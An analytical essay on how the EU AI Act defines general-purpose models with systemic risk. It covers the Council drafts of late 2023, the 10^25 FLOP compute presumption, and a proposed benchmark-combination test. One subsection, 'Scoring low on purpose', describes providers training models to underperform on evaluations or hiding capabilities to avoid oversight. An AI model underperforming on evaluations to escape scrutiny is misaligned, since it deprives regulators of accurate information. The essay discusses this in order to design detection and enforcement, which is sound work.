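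The presidency therefore addressed its next text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, to divided governments. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that their ambassadors were due to discuss it on 1 December and that the three states still did not support the presidency's approach. The duties no longer involved outside testers and independent auditors, as they had in October. The presidency called the remaining duties "only very limited obligations" and wrote that it had taken the delegations' latest feedback into account.

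The note does not give any reason for its choice of criteria or name the three governments, but press accounts make it plausible that their opposition contributed to this retreat.

### Two drafts, eight days apart

The draft of 28 November turned the October sketch into articles. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* was circulating by 6 December, when the final trilogue was due to begin. Its header indicates that changes are marked against the second version of a Commission proposal. The Commission had evidently been drafting too, so comparing the two texts shows what changed but not which institution wanted the changes.

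| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability standard | beyond the state of the art | match or exceed the most advanced models | as in November | as in November |
| Compute presumption | no figure | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Reach | separate tier for widely used systems | separate condition for models | definition of systemic risk, and annex | definition of systemic risk, and annex |
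| Models their providers must evaluate | all | all | systemic risk only | systemic risk only |
| Commission's later powers | set out tools, adjust threshold | update thresholds | amend thresholds, supplement benchmarks | amend thresholds, supplement benchmarks |
| Rebuttal must show | model not very capable | no systemic risk | no systemic risk | no systemic risk |

Under the November text of the Council of the European Union, a model would count as having systemic risk if it met any of three conditions. The first was that it had high-impact capabilities, which had to be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks. The second was that it had a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach. The third was that the AI Office decided its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

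The wording on evaluation is almost identical to that of the present Article 51(1)(a). This draft also contains the definition of high-impact capabilities, with its comparison to capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models. Both drafts kept the definition unchanged, so the uncertainty over which models, which capabilities and whose records it refers to dates from at least late November. Neither draft explained how to make the comparison.

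The presidency may not have expected anyone to make it soon. In its covering note, the presidency told the ambassadors that the proposal "initially" classified models "using two quantitative thresholds", one for compute and one for business users. The draft article also contained a capability test, but the note did not mention evaluation as another way for a model to enter the class.

The November draft listed its three conditions without an "or" between them, but its procedural article referred to models that met "points (a) or (b)", which suggests that one was enough. The December draft made this explicit by adding that a model need only meet "any of the following criteria".

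### The tenfold change in the threshold

In November the threshold for the compute presumption started at 10^26 operations. The same figure had appeared in an October 2023 US executive order that imposed reporting duties on companies and, as an example, in a research paper that July. By 6 December the threshold had fallen to 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators had debated figures from 10^21 to 10^26.

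Using estimates from the research organisation Epoch, Bas listed nine models above 10^24 operations, including GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, PaLM 2 at 7.3 × 10^24 and Claude 2 at 3.9 × 10^24. Only GPT-4, the model behind the most powerful version of ChatGPT, was above 10^25, and none was above 10^26. The November presumption would therefore have covered none of the nine, while the December presumption covered only GPT-4.

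A threshold above every existing model fits the October idea of a class for models beyond the state of the art. It fits less well with the definition in the same November draft, under which a model only had to match the most advanced ones. GPT-4 would have been an obvious candidate under that definition but was far below the threshold for the presumption. Lowering the threshold made it more consistent with the definition and brought the law closer to Tudorache's stated aim of covering ChatGPT. But neither draft gives a reason for the change, and the politics of that week could explain it just as well.

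The December text also added the word "cumulative" to the compute count, and required notification when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the requirements. Under the November text, the deadline started only once a model met them. The new wording suits compute much better than capability, which a company can't set in advance.

### What happened to reach

In October, the presidency suggested a separate tier for general-purpose systems used at scale, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million end users. In November, it moved the business-user threshold from the rules for systems to the rules for models. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would be presumed to have a significant impact on the market, regardless of its capabilities.

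Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models wanted to go much further in this direction. In a proposal of 1 December, Stanford CRFM recommended that the stricter tier depend on "demonstrated societal/systemic impact", because impact was the main reason for governments to scrutinise a model. The law would state the principle, and the AI Office would set the threshold and be able to change it quickly. Possible measures included:

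- paying customers and queries to the model;
- products built on it, especially high-risk ones;
- total users of those products.

CRFM acknowledged that providers would know only some of these numbers. For the rest, it compared models to scientific papers. Researchers can't see everyone who uses their paper, but others can count the later papers that cite it. Regulators could count a model's uses in much the same way if every product had to declare the models it depended on. The law could also mention other measures, in case nobody could measure impact well enough by the time the law applied.

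The proposal's main weakness is that a model's impact becomes visible only after people have started using it, when it may already have done harm. Bas made this objection to counting users, although he thought the count could help anticipate how widely an incident would affect society. Google added that a model with few users could still have large consequences if those users made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another for trivial tasks. A capability criterion, however, can miss a mediocre model built into thousands of products. Stanford CRFM presented its plan as a compromise between the negotiators, not as its view of ideal regulation.

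By 6 December, reach was no longer a separate route into the class. The drafters had moved the phrase "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach" into the definition of systemic risk, and the 10,000-user presumption into the annex for designation. The AI Office could cite a model's popularity as a reason to designate it, but popularity no longer put a model in the class automatically.

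The move left drafting errors. The December draft still allowed designation of models equivalent to those in "points a) and b)", although point (b) was now the designation power itself. The final Article 51 corrects the cross-reference so that it covers only point (a). In the annex of the December draft, the line on reach still had a stray number 4 in front of it and an unclosed bracket.

Recital 111 still has nearly the same structure as the November test, with reach as an alternative to capability. A footnote in the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the Commission's vice-president for technology, quotes the recital's two grounds for considering a model systemic: high-impact capabilities, or a "significant impact on the internal market" because of its reach. Read alone, the recital would include a weak but very popular model. Article 51 contains no such condition,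 so that model would be included only if the Commission designated it.

The definition of systemic risk changed again after 6 December. The December wording required a significant impact due to reach "and" actual or foreseeable harm, while under the Act the impact can come from either. A dangerous model with few users fits the final definition better than the December one.

### Benchmarks in the annex, evaluation in the duties

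In November the annex for designation listed three criteria for the AI Office to consider: the number of parameters or the size and quality of the data, the cost of training, and "performance benchmarks". It did not specify which benchmarks to use or what score would be enough.

The December annex was longer, and its criterion on capability had some content. It covered "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities", including:

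- the number of tasks a model can do without additional training;
- its ability to learn new, distinct tasks;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it has access to.

Another criterion was the types of input and output a model handles, with state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type. The draft mentioned biological sequences as a specific type. This criterion would let the Commission compare an image model with other image models. Compute became a separate criterion, whereas the November annex had included it only through the cost of training. Annex XIII of the Act follows this list closely and still contains no score.

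The clearest gain for benchmarks in December was the Commission's new power to "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The November covering note had said that the Commission could keep benchmarks "up to date", but the draft article contained no benchmarks and let the Commission update only the thresholds. For the legal instrument, the Council of the European Union had proposed implementing acts, which it favoured because they gave member states a larger role, though the presidency expected to make some concessions to the Parliament. The December draft instead used delegated acts, which the Parliament can block.

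*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, which relied on a leaked text of 7 December, describes a slightly different result, in which a model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it exceeded 10^25 operations or if benchmarks still "to be defined" indicated so. That would have given test scores the same legal effect as compute. The draft of 6 December bases the presumption on compute alone, as the Act does, so the paper's wording may just be a loose description of the power to add benchmarks.

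The negotiations made benchmarks part of classification but reduced the evidence available for applying them. The November draft required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. In December, this duty and the requirement for a detailed description of evaluation methods and results moved to the article on models with systemic risk. Other providers still had to document their evaluation results, but no longer had to evaluate to that standard.

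This change probably weakened the capability test more than any change to the test itself. Under the November draft, a company whose model was near the frontier but below the compute threshold would have had to evaluate it properly, and the results could have shown whether the model belonged in the class. Under the December draft and the Act, the duty to evaluate applies only once a model is in the class. The change spares small developers an expensive duty, but a rule limited to models near the frontier, which neither draft contains, could have done the same.

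The grounds for rebuttal also shifted from capability to systemic risk. In October a provider could escape the heavier duties by showing that its model was not very capable. From November it had to show that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", exceptionally presented no systemic risk. This is harder for a provider whose model used a lot of compute but turned out mediocre, because it wants to show that the presumption about capability was wrong. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let providers challenge that presumption anyway, which brings back much of the October rule.

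After 6 December the negotiators also strengthened the wording on future benchmarks, replacing the draft's "is empowered" with "shall" in Article 51(3). The change makes it harder for the Commission to treat the power as purely optional, but the Act sets no deadline for the first benchmark and lets the Commission judge when one is necessary.

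## Why did training compute become the working presumption?

Compute became the working trigger partly by default, because the Act set no deadline for the first benchmark. The Commission had not adopted one when the duties for model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. A proposal for combining benchmarks appeared in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 October, but it was advice from outside experts, not Commission policy. A provider that wanted to know in August whether its model would be classified as having systemic risk could count the operations used in training, but it had no official list of tests to run.

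There are also arguments for compute on its merits. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute tracks risk and the developer's budget, that it is easy to measure and hard to cut without weakening the model, and that developers can know it before training and outsiders can check it. A JRC study with the same main title, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), covers similar ground in more technical detail. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

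Both works came after the political deal of December 2023, so they cannot show why the negotiators chose compute. Neither can the JRC's own first study of these rules. According to the editors' note in Erben and colleagues, the JRC began that internal study with two outside experts after the deal, and it produced preliminary findings on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk in 2024. One clear conclusion was that more scientific work was needed. The JRC then recruited 15 outside experts, whose work between September 2024 and June 2025 led to six studies, including the one on compute.

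### Knowing before the model exists

The clearest advantage of compute over benchmarks is that developers can estimate it from their plans, before there is a model to test. The two-week deadline for notification depends on this.

It is less clear how early the provider knows. Erben and colleagues divide the process into stages:

| Stage | Usual timing | Estimate of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | very uncertain |
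| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | still quite uncertain |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | more reliable |
| Commitment of resources | up to 2 weeks before | high confidence |
| End of training | typically 2–6 months after the start | certain |

The study recommends that providers notify the Commission when they commit their resources. Elsewhere it puts the right moment at one to three weeks before training, or three to four, so these timings are rough. They are based on limited public information and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Even on the shortest estimate, the Commission would hear about a model months before training ended.

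Erben and colleagues concede that information gathered before a model has been trained may be of little use for assessing its risk. Heim and Koessler suggest a more convincing use for an early compute estimate: the developer can tighten its security before a large training run, making the model harder to steal.

The timing argument supports using compute for the first notice, but not relying on it once the model is finished, because testers can evaluate a model during training and again before release. It also depends on training having a clear start. A company that keeps updating an existing model may never reach a single moment when it commits to crossing the threshold.

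### A simple number with disputed contents

The European Commission's guidelines give a practical reason for using compute. It combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples in one figure that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". The passage concerns the lower threshold of 10^23 and also calls compute an "imperfect proxy", but the practical reason applies at 10^25 too. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports compute "for now", partly because providers will already be tracking it to work out their energy use. The submission also calls for a capability-based alternative.

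The arithmetic is accurate enough for most models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent. Erben and colleagues compared this kind of estimate with estimates based on chips and running time for 23 models. The two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

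The difference between the two methods hardly matters for a model at 4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold by either method, but it can decide the outcome for a model close to the threshold. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues would take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 9.5 × 10^24 and puts the model just below the threshold.

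Agreeing on what to count is harder. Recital 111 defines the total broadly, but Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a large dataset, because the research linking compute to performance measured only that. Erben and colleagues would count computation that directly contributes to changing the final model's parameters. Their rule excludes most computation used to generate synthetic data, since developers can reuse the data to train other models, although Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the recital lists synthetic data generation.

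In 2024 the choice made little difference, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. By 2025 it mattered more. Post-training, the stages after pre-training, took roughly 20 percent of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Generating each move of training data took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 needed to train on it. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but Erben and colleagues report that similar self-play methods are emerging in language models.

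The German information institute FIZ Karlsruhe rejected the claim that training compute is a simple measure. Its reply to the Commission's 2025 consultation, *GPAI Consultation*, calls training compute "hard to determine while being imprecise". The reply concerned the threshold for general-purpose models, which many small developers would have to check. The objection is weaker near 10^25, because a company that spends millions on chips has good reason to track their use carefully.

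### Can outsiders check it?

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that the company can therefore confirm the scale of a training run without seeing the model's design or data. A benchmark score is harder to confirm because the checker needs access to the model and may have to rerun the tests.

So far this advantage is partly theoretical. The Commission can ask a provider for two estimates and compare them, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. But a provider can invent two figures that agree, and even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Records from cloud companies would help more, but about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and the EU's legal authority to demand the records is unclear. Some developers also belong to the same company as their cloud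 supplier.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for the compute their providers report. Benchmark scores would then be used to check the reported compute, which is itself used as a substitute for such scores.

Compute seems harder to manipulate than a benchmark score, which, as Bas warned, a developer can lower on purpose. A developer that cuts training compute without changing its methods generally gets a weaker model. However, a developer with better methods can reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress rather than circumvention, which may be fair to the developer, but the threshold still misses the model.

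A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, while the European Commission's older questions and answers put it at tens of millions of euros. The lower figure covers only the chips for the final run, at a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100, which Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. It also implies that the chips run at about 70 percent of their peak speed, whereas Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as typical.

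On either estimate, a student project is very unlikely to cross the threshold by accident, but this protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years. At that rate, the same run costs about a quarter as much after four years.

### What the presumption does in law

A legal presumption infers a fact that is hard to prove from one that is easy to prove. English courts, for example, can presume that a person has died if nobody has heard from them for seven years, unless there is evidence that they are alive. Article 51(2) similarly presumes that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

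The presumption means the Commission needs only a model's training compute figure, and the provider has to argue against the presumption if it disagrees. Otherwise, the Commission would have to prove that the model has high-impact capabilities, which would require settling which models to compare, on which skills and with whose test results.

The European Commission's guidelines require the provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". This demanding standard suggests that a model stays in the class if the evidence is evenly balanced. The provider must meet the heavier duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

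The two sides still argue about capability. A company that uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model only has to show that this particular model doesn't match the capabilities of the most advanced ones. It doesn't have to dispute the figure or show that compute is a bad measure in general.

But a provider that notifies before training has to argue from forecasts, and one argument for using compute is that such forecasts are hard to make. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that the forecasts were probably still "highly unreliable". Erben and colleagues also expect providers to find forecasting difficult and suggest comparing the planned model's design or functions with those of existing models.

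The presumption leaves the problem of measuring capability unsolved and shifts most of it from the Commission to the provider. There is a reasonable case for this, since the provider knows far more about its own model than the Commission does. But the provider has no special insight into what "match or exceed" means, and it may know less than the Commission about its rivals' unpublished results.

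Recital 111 describes compute as an approximation of capability given the state of the art when the Act entered into force. It calls the threshold "initial" and provides for the Commission to adjust it and supplement it with benchmarks. The justification for using compute is therefore a factual claim about a particular time, and later evidence can undermine it. The recital also says that both the compute threshold and the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of capability.

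The Commission has added little evidence of its own. Its guidelines explain the presumption by calling compute a "relevant metric" for identifying high-impact capabilities, citing the recital. Its older questions and answers say that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and may be updated so that it "continues to single out" those models.

### How well compute predicts capability

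The strongest evidence for compute concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. Loss falls in a fairly regular way as training compute grows, a pattern known as a scaling law. A common form is

loss ≈ E + a / C^b

where C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from data. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the removable part by the same proportion. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart from the research organisation Epoch AI that covers 231 language models, and larger training runs clearly go with lower loss.

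The Act's test is about what models can do, though, which is only indirectly related to how well they predict text. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Article 51(2) uses compute to presume capabilities, not risk, so its accuracy depends only on the first two correlations. The correlation between loss and capabilities is uneven. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, and on some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, although on some of those tasks even larger models did better again.

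The evidence on benchmarks is weaker than the evidence on loss. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates weakly with performance across many tasks taken together, but still allows some prediction of benchmark results. It does not reliably predict performance on a single task. Compute is therefore some guide to whether a model qualifies if "match or exceed" refers to overall capability, but a poor guide if matching the best in any one skill is enough.

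Results on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, show that a model can improve substantially at one skill with little additional training compute. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80 percent of the problems right. Researchers then raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 percent by fine-tuning it on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2 percent as much compute as the model's original training. With similar techniques, a model with 125 million parameters reached 63 percent. These scores are still well short of 80 percent, and the small models seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across subjects. Broad capability may therefore follow compute more closely than skill on one test does.

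Erben and colleagues conclude that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability "has weakened". Developers now get more from synthetic data and post-training, and many models improve when given more computation for each answer. This per-answer computation happens after training, so the legal total excludes it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, describes the EU presumption as "silent" on it. The paper still calls compute thresholds "a useful pre-screen" for finding models that may be highly capable.

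Algorithmic progress can undermine the presumption. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. On those figures, a model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10^25. They respond that developers improve their largest models too, so the order of models may stay much the same while all of them get better. That works for a test that compares models with one another, as long as better methods spread fairly evenly. But if one developer keeps a much better method secret, its model can reach the frontier with far less compute than its rivals used.

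The other problem is that a fixed threshold set near the frontier ends up far below it as training runs grow, even if every developer uses the same methods. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At the lower rate, the largest runs grow 64-fold in three years. Erben and colleagues expected the threshold to capture older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007. They argue that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that using one to track a fixed level of capability becomes harder as methods improve. Partly for this reason, they recommended a higher threshold.

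None of this tests the presumption directly. A direct test would count how many models on each side of 10^25 match the most advanced ones. That would require an agreed measure of capability, and compute is used in large part because there isn't one.

### Does being easy to measure make it a good measure?

Critics object that a number can be easy to obtain and precise but still measure the wrong thing. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and capability was becoming less predictable and that smaller models often outperformed larger ones. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* cites her work and objects that factors other than compute affect capability, and that factors other than capability affect risk. Cohere develops language models and has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them, but the evidence above supports its first objection.

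Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They argue that compute should serve only as an "initial filter" to identify models for closer examination, and that evaluations should determine which safeguards those models need. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a certain level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does. On this view, a crude measure is acceptable if crossing the threshold has modest consequences and the provider can correct mistakes later.

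The Act fits this description only partly. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks and protect it against theft, which goes well beyond a closer look. Heim and Koessler still find the Act mostly consistent with their approach, because codes of practice can match the safeguards to the results of evaluations and because providers can contest the presumption. Both mechanisms help when the threshold covers a model unnecessarily. Such a mistake does limited harm, since the evaluation itself may show that the model needs few safeguards.

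Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake, and the filter doesn't lead to further assessment of models below the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues answer Hooker's point about small, capable models by noting that the Commission can designate them under Article 51(1)(b). They are right about the law, but the Commission first has to notice such a model and establish what it can do, and a compute figure below the threshold gives it no reason to look.

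## How could benchmark scores be turned into a legal test?

To find a capable model below the compute threshold, the Commission would have to test models and apply a rule for interpreting the results. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the most developed version of such a rule. They propose running a model on several public benchmarks, combining its scores into one number, and comparing that number with a chosen reference model's. A model that did at least as well would count as having high-impact capabilities.

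The proposal is one of the outside studies for the JRC and does not represent the Commission's position. The three experts write that their study does not address whether their method would be a suitable technical tool under Article 51(1)(a).

Even so, the proposal settles some points that Article 3(64) leaves open. It compares models on overall capability and treats "the most advanced models" as a group. The threshold would fall between the least capable model in the group and the most capable one outside it. The regulator would still have to use "legal, policy and risk considerations" to decide which models belong in the group.

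### Choosing the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest five conditions for including a benchmark:

- Researchers and companies generally accept it. More than 100 citations would be one rough sign.
- It measures general ability, or adds a skill that the other tests miss.
- It is not saturated. They count a benchmark as saturated once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score.
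- Its questions are public, so that providers can test their own models.
- It is affordable, which means roughly $1,000 in fees and three days of one skilled person's work at most.

They propose six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest of five levels in a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified, which covers software repair, and MLE-bench, which covers machine-learning engineering, test agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

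The agent tests are expensive, so the proposal would use a "lite" version of MLE-bench and only 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. This makes the results less precise. If a model solves half of the 50 tasks, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to which tasks happen to be chosen) is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 if it solves half of all 500.

Some of the conditions also conflict. Public questions let a provider work out its own classification, but they can easily end up in a model's training data. The study suggests that the regulator could keep hidden questions to check for this, but a provider could not then reproduce the whole test.

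A benchmark can quickly stop being useful. According to the study, HumanEval, for example, may no longer have separated the leading models by May 2025. But the one-point rule would still allow it, because the three best scores in the study's own data are 97.0, 95.1 and 93.9 percent.

### From four scores to one number

The technique for combining scores comes from a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto on "observational scaling laws". Developers find ordinary scaling laws by training models of different sizes and measuring each one. Ruan and colleagues instead analysed benchmark results for existing models. Three underlying components explained 97 percent of the variation in those results and were related to the logarithm of training compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues use the same technique to extract a component, but their score doesn't include compute.

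Their first step is to standardise the scores. Ten points is a big difference on a test where most models score about the same, and a small one where scores range widely. For each test, they subtract the average score of all the models and divide by the spread:

standardised score = (score − average) ÷ spread

A model with a standardised score of 0 is average on that test, and one with a score of 1 is above average by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

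The next step is principal component analysis, or PCA. If there were only two tests, programming and biology, each model could be plotted as a dot on a chart, with programming scores along the bottom and biology scores up the side. If models that are good at programming are usually good at biology too, the dots form a long, thin cloud sloping upwards. PCA finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. A model's position along that line is its score on the first principal component. The second component runs at right angles to the first, and in this example it would separate models that are better at programming from those that are better at biology.

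With four tests, the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same. The direction of the line gives each test a weight. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, the weights were almost equal, at 26 percent for MMLU-Pro, 25 percent each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 23 percent for HumanEval.

The study interprets the first component as "general capabilities", since a model that scores high on it tends to do well on all the tests. This is plausible, but principal component analysis (PCA) finds whatever accounts for the most variation in the models' scores, and that may include things other than ability. A model that often fails to submit an answer will do badly on every test, and PCA doesn't distinguish this from ignorance. The study acknowledges that nobody has fully demonstrated how to interpret the component.

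It also argues that the choice of tests matters less than one might expect, because machine-learning methods tend to rank similarly across benchmarks. The cited work concerns ImageNet, a collection of pictures, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

Once the averages, spreads and weights are fixed, the whole calculation reduces to one line:

Score = 2.60P + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

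P is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. Each is a fraction, so 73.5 percent is 0.735. Subtracting 5.25 gives an average model a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier, even though the PCA weights are nearly equal, because the models' results vary least on it. The published weights imply a spread of about 15 percentage points on GPQA-diamond and 20 to 24 on the others.

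### Four questions from the threshold

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model. They call this an arbitrary choice for February 2025 and suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July. For GPT-4o, the formula gives

2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25 ≈ 0.977

The study's table gives GPT-4o a score of 0.993, which becomes the threshold, but the printed formula gives it a slightly lower score. The difference is small enough to come from rounding in the printed weights, but it would matter in law because a provider using the formula would find that GPT-4o falls below the threshold based on its own score. A regulator would have to publish the weights to more decimal places.

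The next model in the table is Mistral Large 2411, a November 2024 model from the French company Mistral:

2.60 × 0.697 + 3.27 × 0.419 + 2.30 × 0.556 + 1.98 × 0.866 − 5.25 ≈ 0.926

Mistral Large's published score is 0.942. It is about 0.051 below GPT-4o's score with either set of figures, so GPT-4o would be in the class and Mistral Large would not. Mistral Large is 8 points better at mathematics but 2 to 4 points worse on each of the other tests.

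To reach the threshold through GPQA-diamond alone, Mistral Large would need to gain about 1.6 percentage points (0.051 ÷ 3.27 ≈ 0.016). The test has 198 questions, so each is worth about half a point. Three more correct answers would leave the model just short, so it would need four.

This is well within the sampling error of the test. For a model that gets 41.9 percent of 198 questions right, the standard error is

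√(0.419 × 0.581 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. The distance to the threshold is less than half of that. With another 198 questions of the same difficulty, Mistral Large could easily have qualified.

Comparing the two models directly is somewhat more precise than this suggests, because they answered the same questions and a hard set would lower both scores. But if a regulator used hidden questions to check a provider's result, it would lose some of that advantage unless it also retested the reference model. The proposal would average three runs on GPQA-diamond, which reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of questions.

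The study also offers a simpler version, which puts every benchmark score on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, GPT-4o scores 63.8 percent and Mistral Large 63.5 percent, and the same nine of the 33 models in the trial reach the threshold. A provider or a judge could follow this calculation much more easily, and it is no less accurate for these models.

The simpler version would also let the regulator weight each skill by how important it thinks that skill is. If it counted mathematics twice, Mistral Large would overtake GPT-4o. A company just above the threshold would have good reason to challenge such a choice, and the regulator would have to defend it on policy grounds, because the data cannot show how important mathematics is.

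### Screening and standard conditions

Most models are nowhere near the frontier, and testing all of them on every benchmark would waste money. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose three steps, with percentages that are only illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65 percent needs no further testing.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. The cut-offs are 40 and 45 percent.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the combined score.

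In the trial data, 14 of the 33 models pass the first step. Either 11 or 13 pass the second, because the wording leaves unclear whether a model must meet both cut-offs or only one. The two models affected are Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which meets only the mathematics cut-off, and Claude 3 Opus, which meets only the science cut-off. Neither reaches the final threshold, and all nine models that reach it pass both screening steps, so the ambiguity does not change the final result.

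The screening and the combined score can still give different results. A model could match OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the table, on science, mathematics and programming, but get only 64 percent on MMLU-Pro. Its combined score would be about 2.69, the third highest in the table, yet the screening would exclude it before anyone had tested its strongest skills.

The proposal also specifies how to run the tests. On the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would write out its reasoning before answering and would get no worked examples. The temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, would be 1. On agent tests, the model would have tools for running commands, running Python code and editing files. Hobbhahn and colleagues don't think the regulator needs to measure each model's best possible performance, because it only has to find relative differences between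 models. That works only if the standard conditions lower every model's score by about the same amount.

#### Scoring low on purpose

A provider might try to lower its model's score to avoid the heavier duties. The study considers two ways to do this: training the model to do worse on the benchmarks, or testing it in a way that hides what it can do.

To address the first, the study proposes banning providers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the result, and relying on statistical analysis and whistleblowers to catch offenders. To address the second, it relies on detailed instructions, which leave little room for manipulation on the question-and-answer tests, although it acknowledges that agent tests are easier to manipulate. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's result would count.

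Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect a company's reputation to discourage cheating, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This is convincing for large reductions. Near the threshold, however, a provider may need its model to miss only four more questions on one test, which no customer would notice and no statistical analysis could reliably detect. A company could also advertise a high score to customers and honestly report a lower one, obtained under the standard conditions, to the regulator. According to the study, most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate setups, such as giving the model 32 worked examples and choosing the best of eight attempts.

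### The trial on 33 models

To show that the method could work, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the four question-and-answer benchmarks on 33 models. They left out the two agent tests, so there is no evidence yet on how well the full set of six would work.

The first component explained 69 percent of the variation in the standardised scores, the second 18 percent and the third 6 percent. If the four tests had been unrelated, each component would have explained about 25 percent, so models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. But the first component, which would decide a model's legal status, leaves out nearly a third of the variation. The three components together explain 93 percent, a little less than in the paper by Ruan and colleagues.

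The study then changed the data and checked how much the ranking moved. It measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models. Tau is 1 if all pairs keep their order and −1 if all of them reverse. Among 33 models there are 528 pairs, so one can convert each result into a number of reversed pairs:

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 2.5 points | 0.966 | 9 |
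| Random noise, 5 points | 0.913 | 23 |
| Random noise, 10 points | 0.818 | 48 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.913–0.932 | 18–23 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.799–0.883 | 31–53 |

The study gives two values for noise of 10 points, 0.7208 and 0.8182. Only the second corresponds to a whole number of pairs, so the first is probably a mistake.

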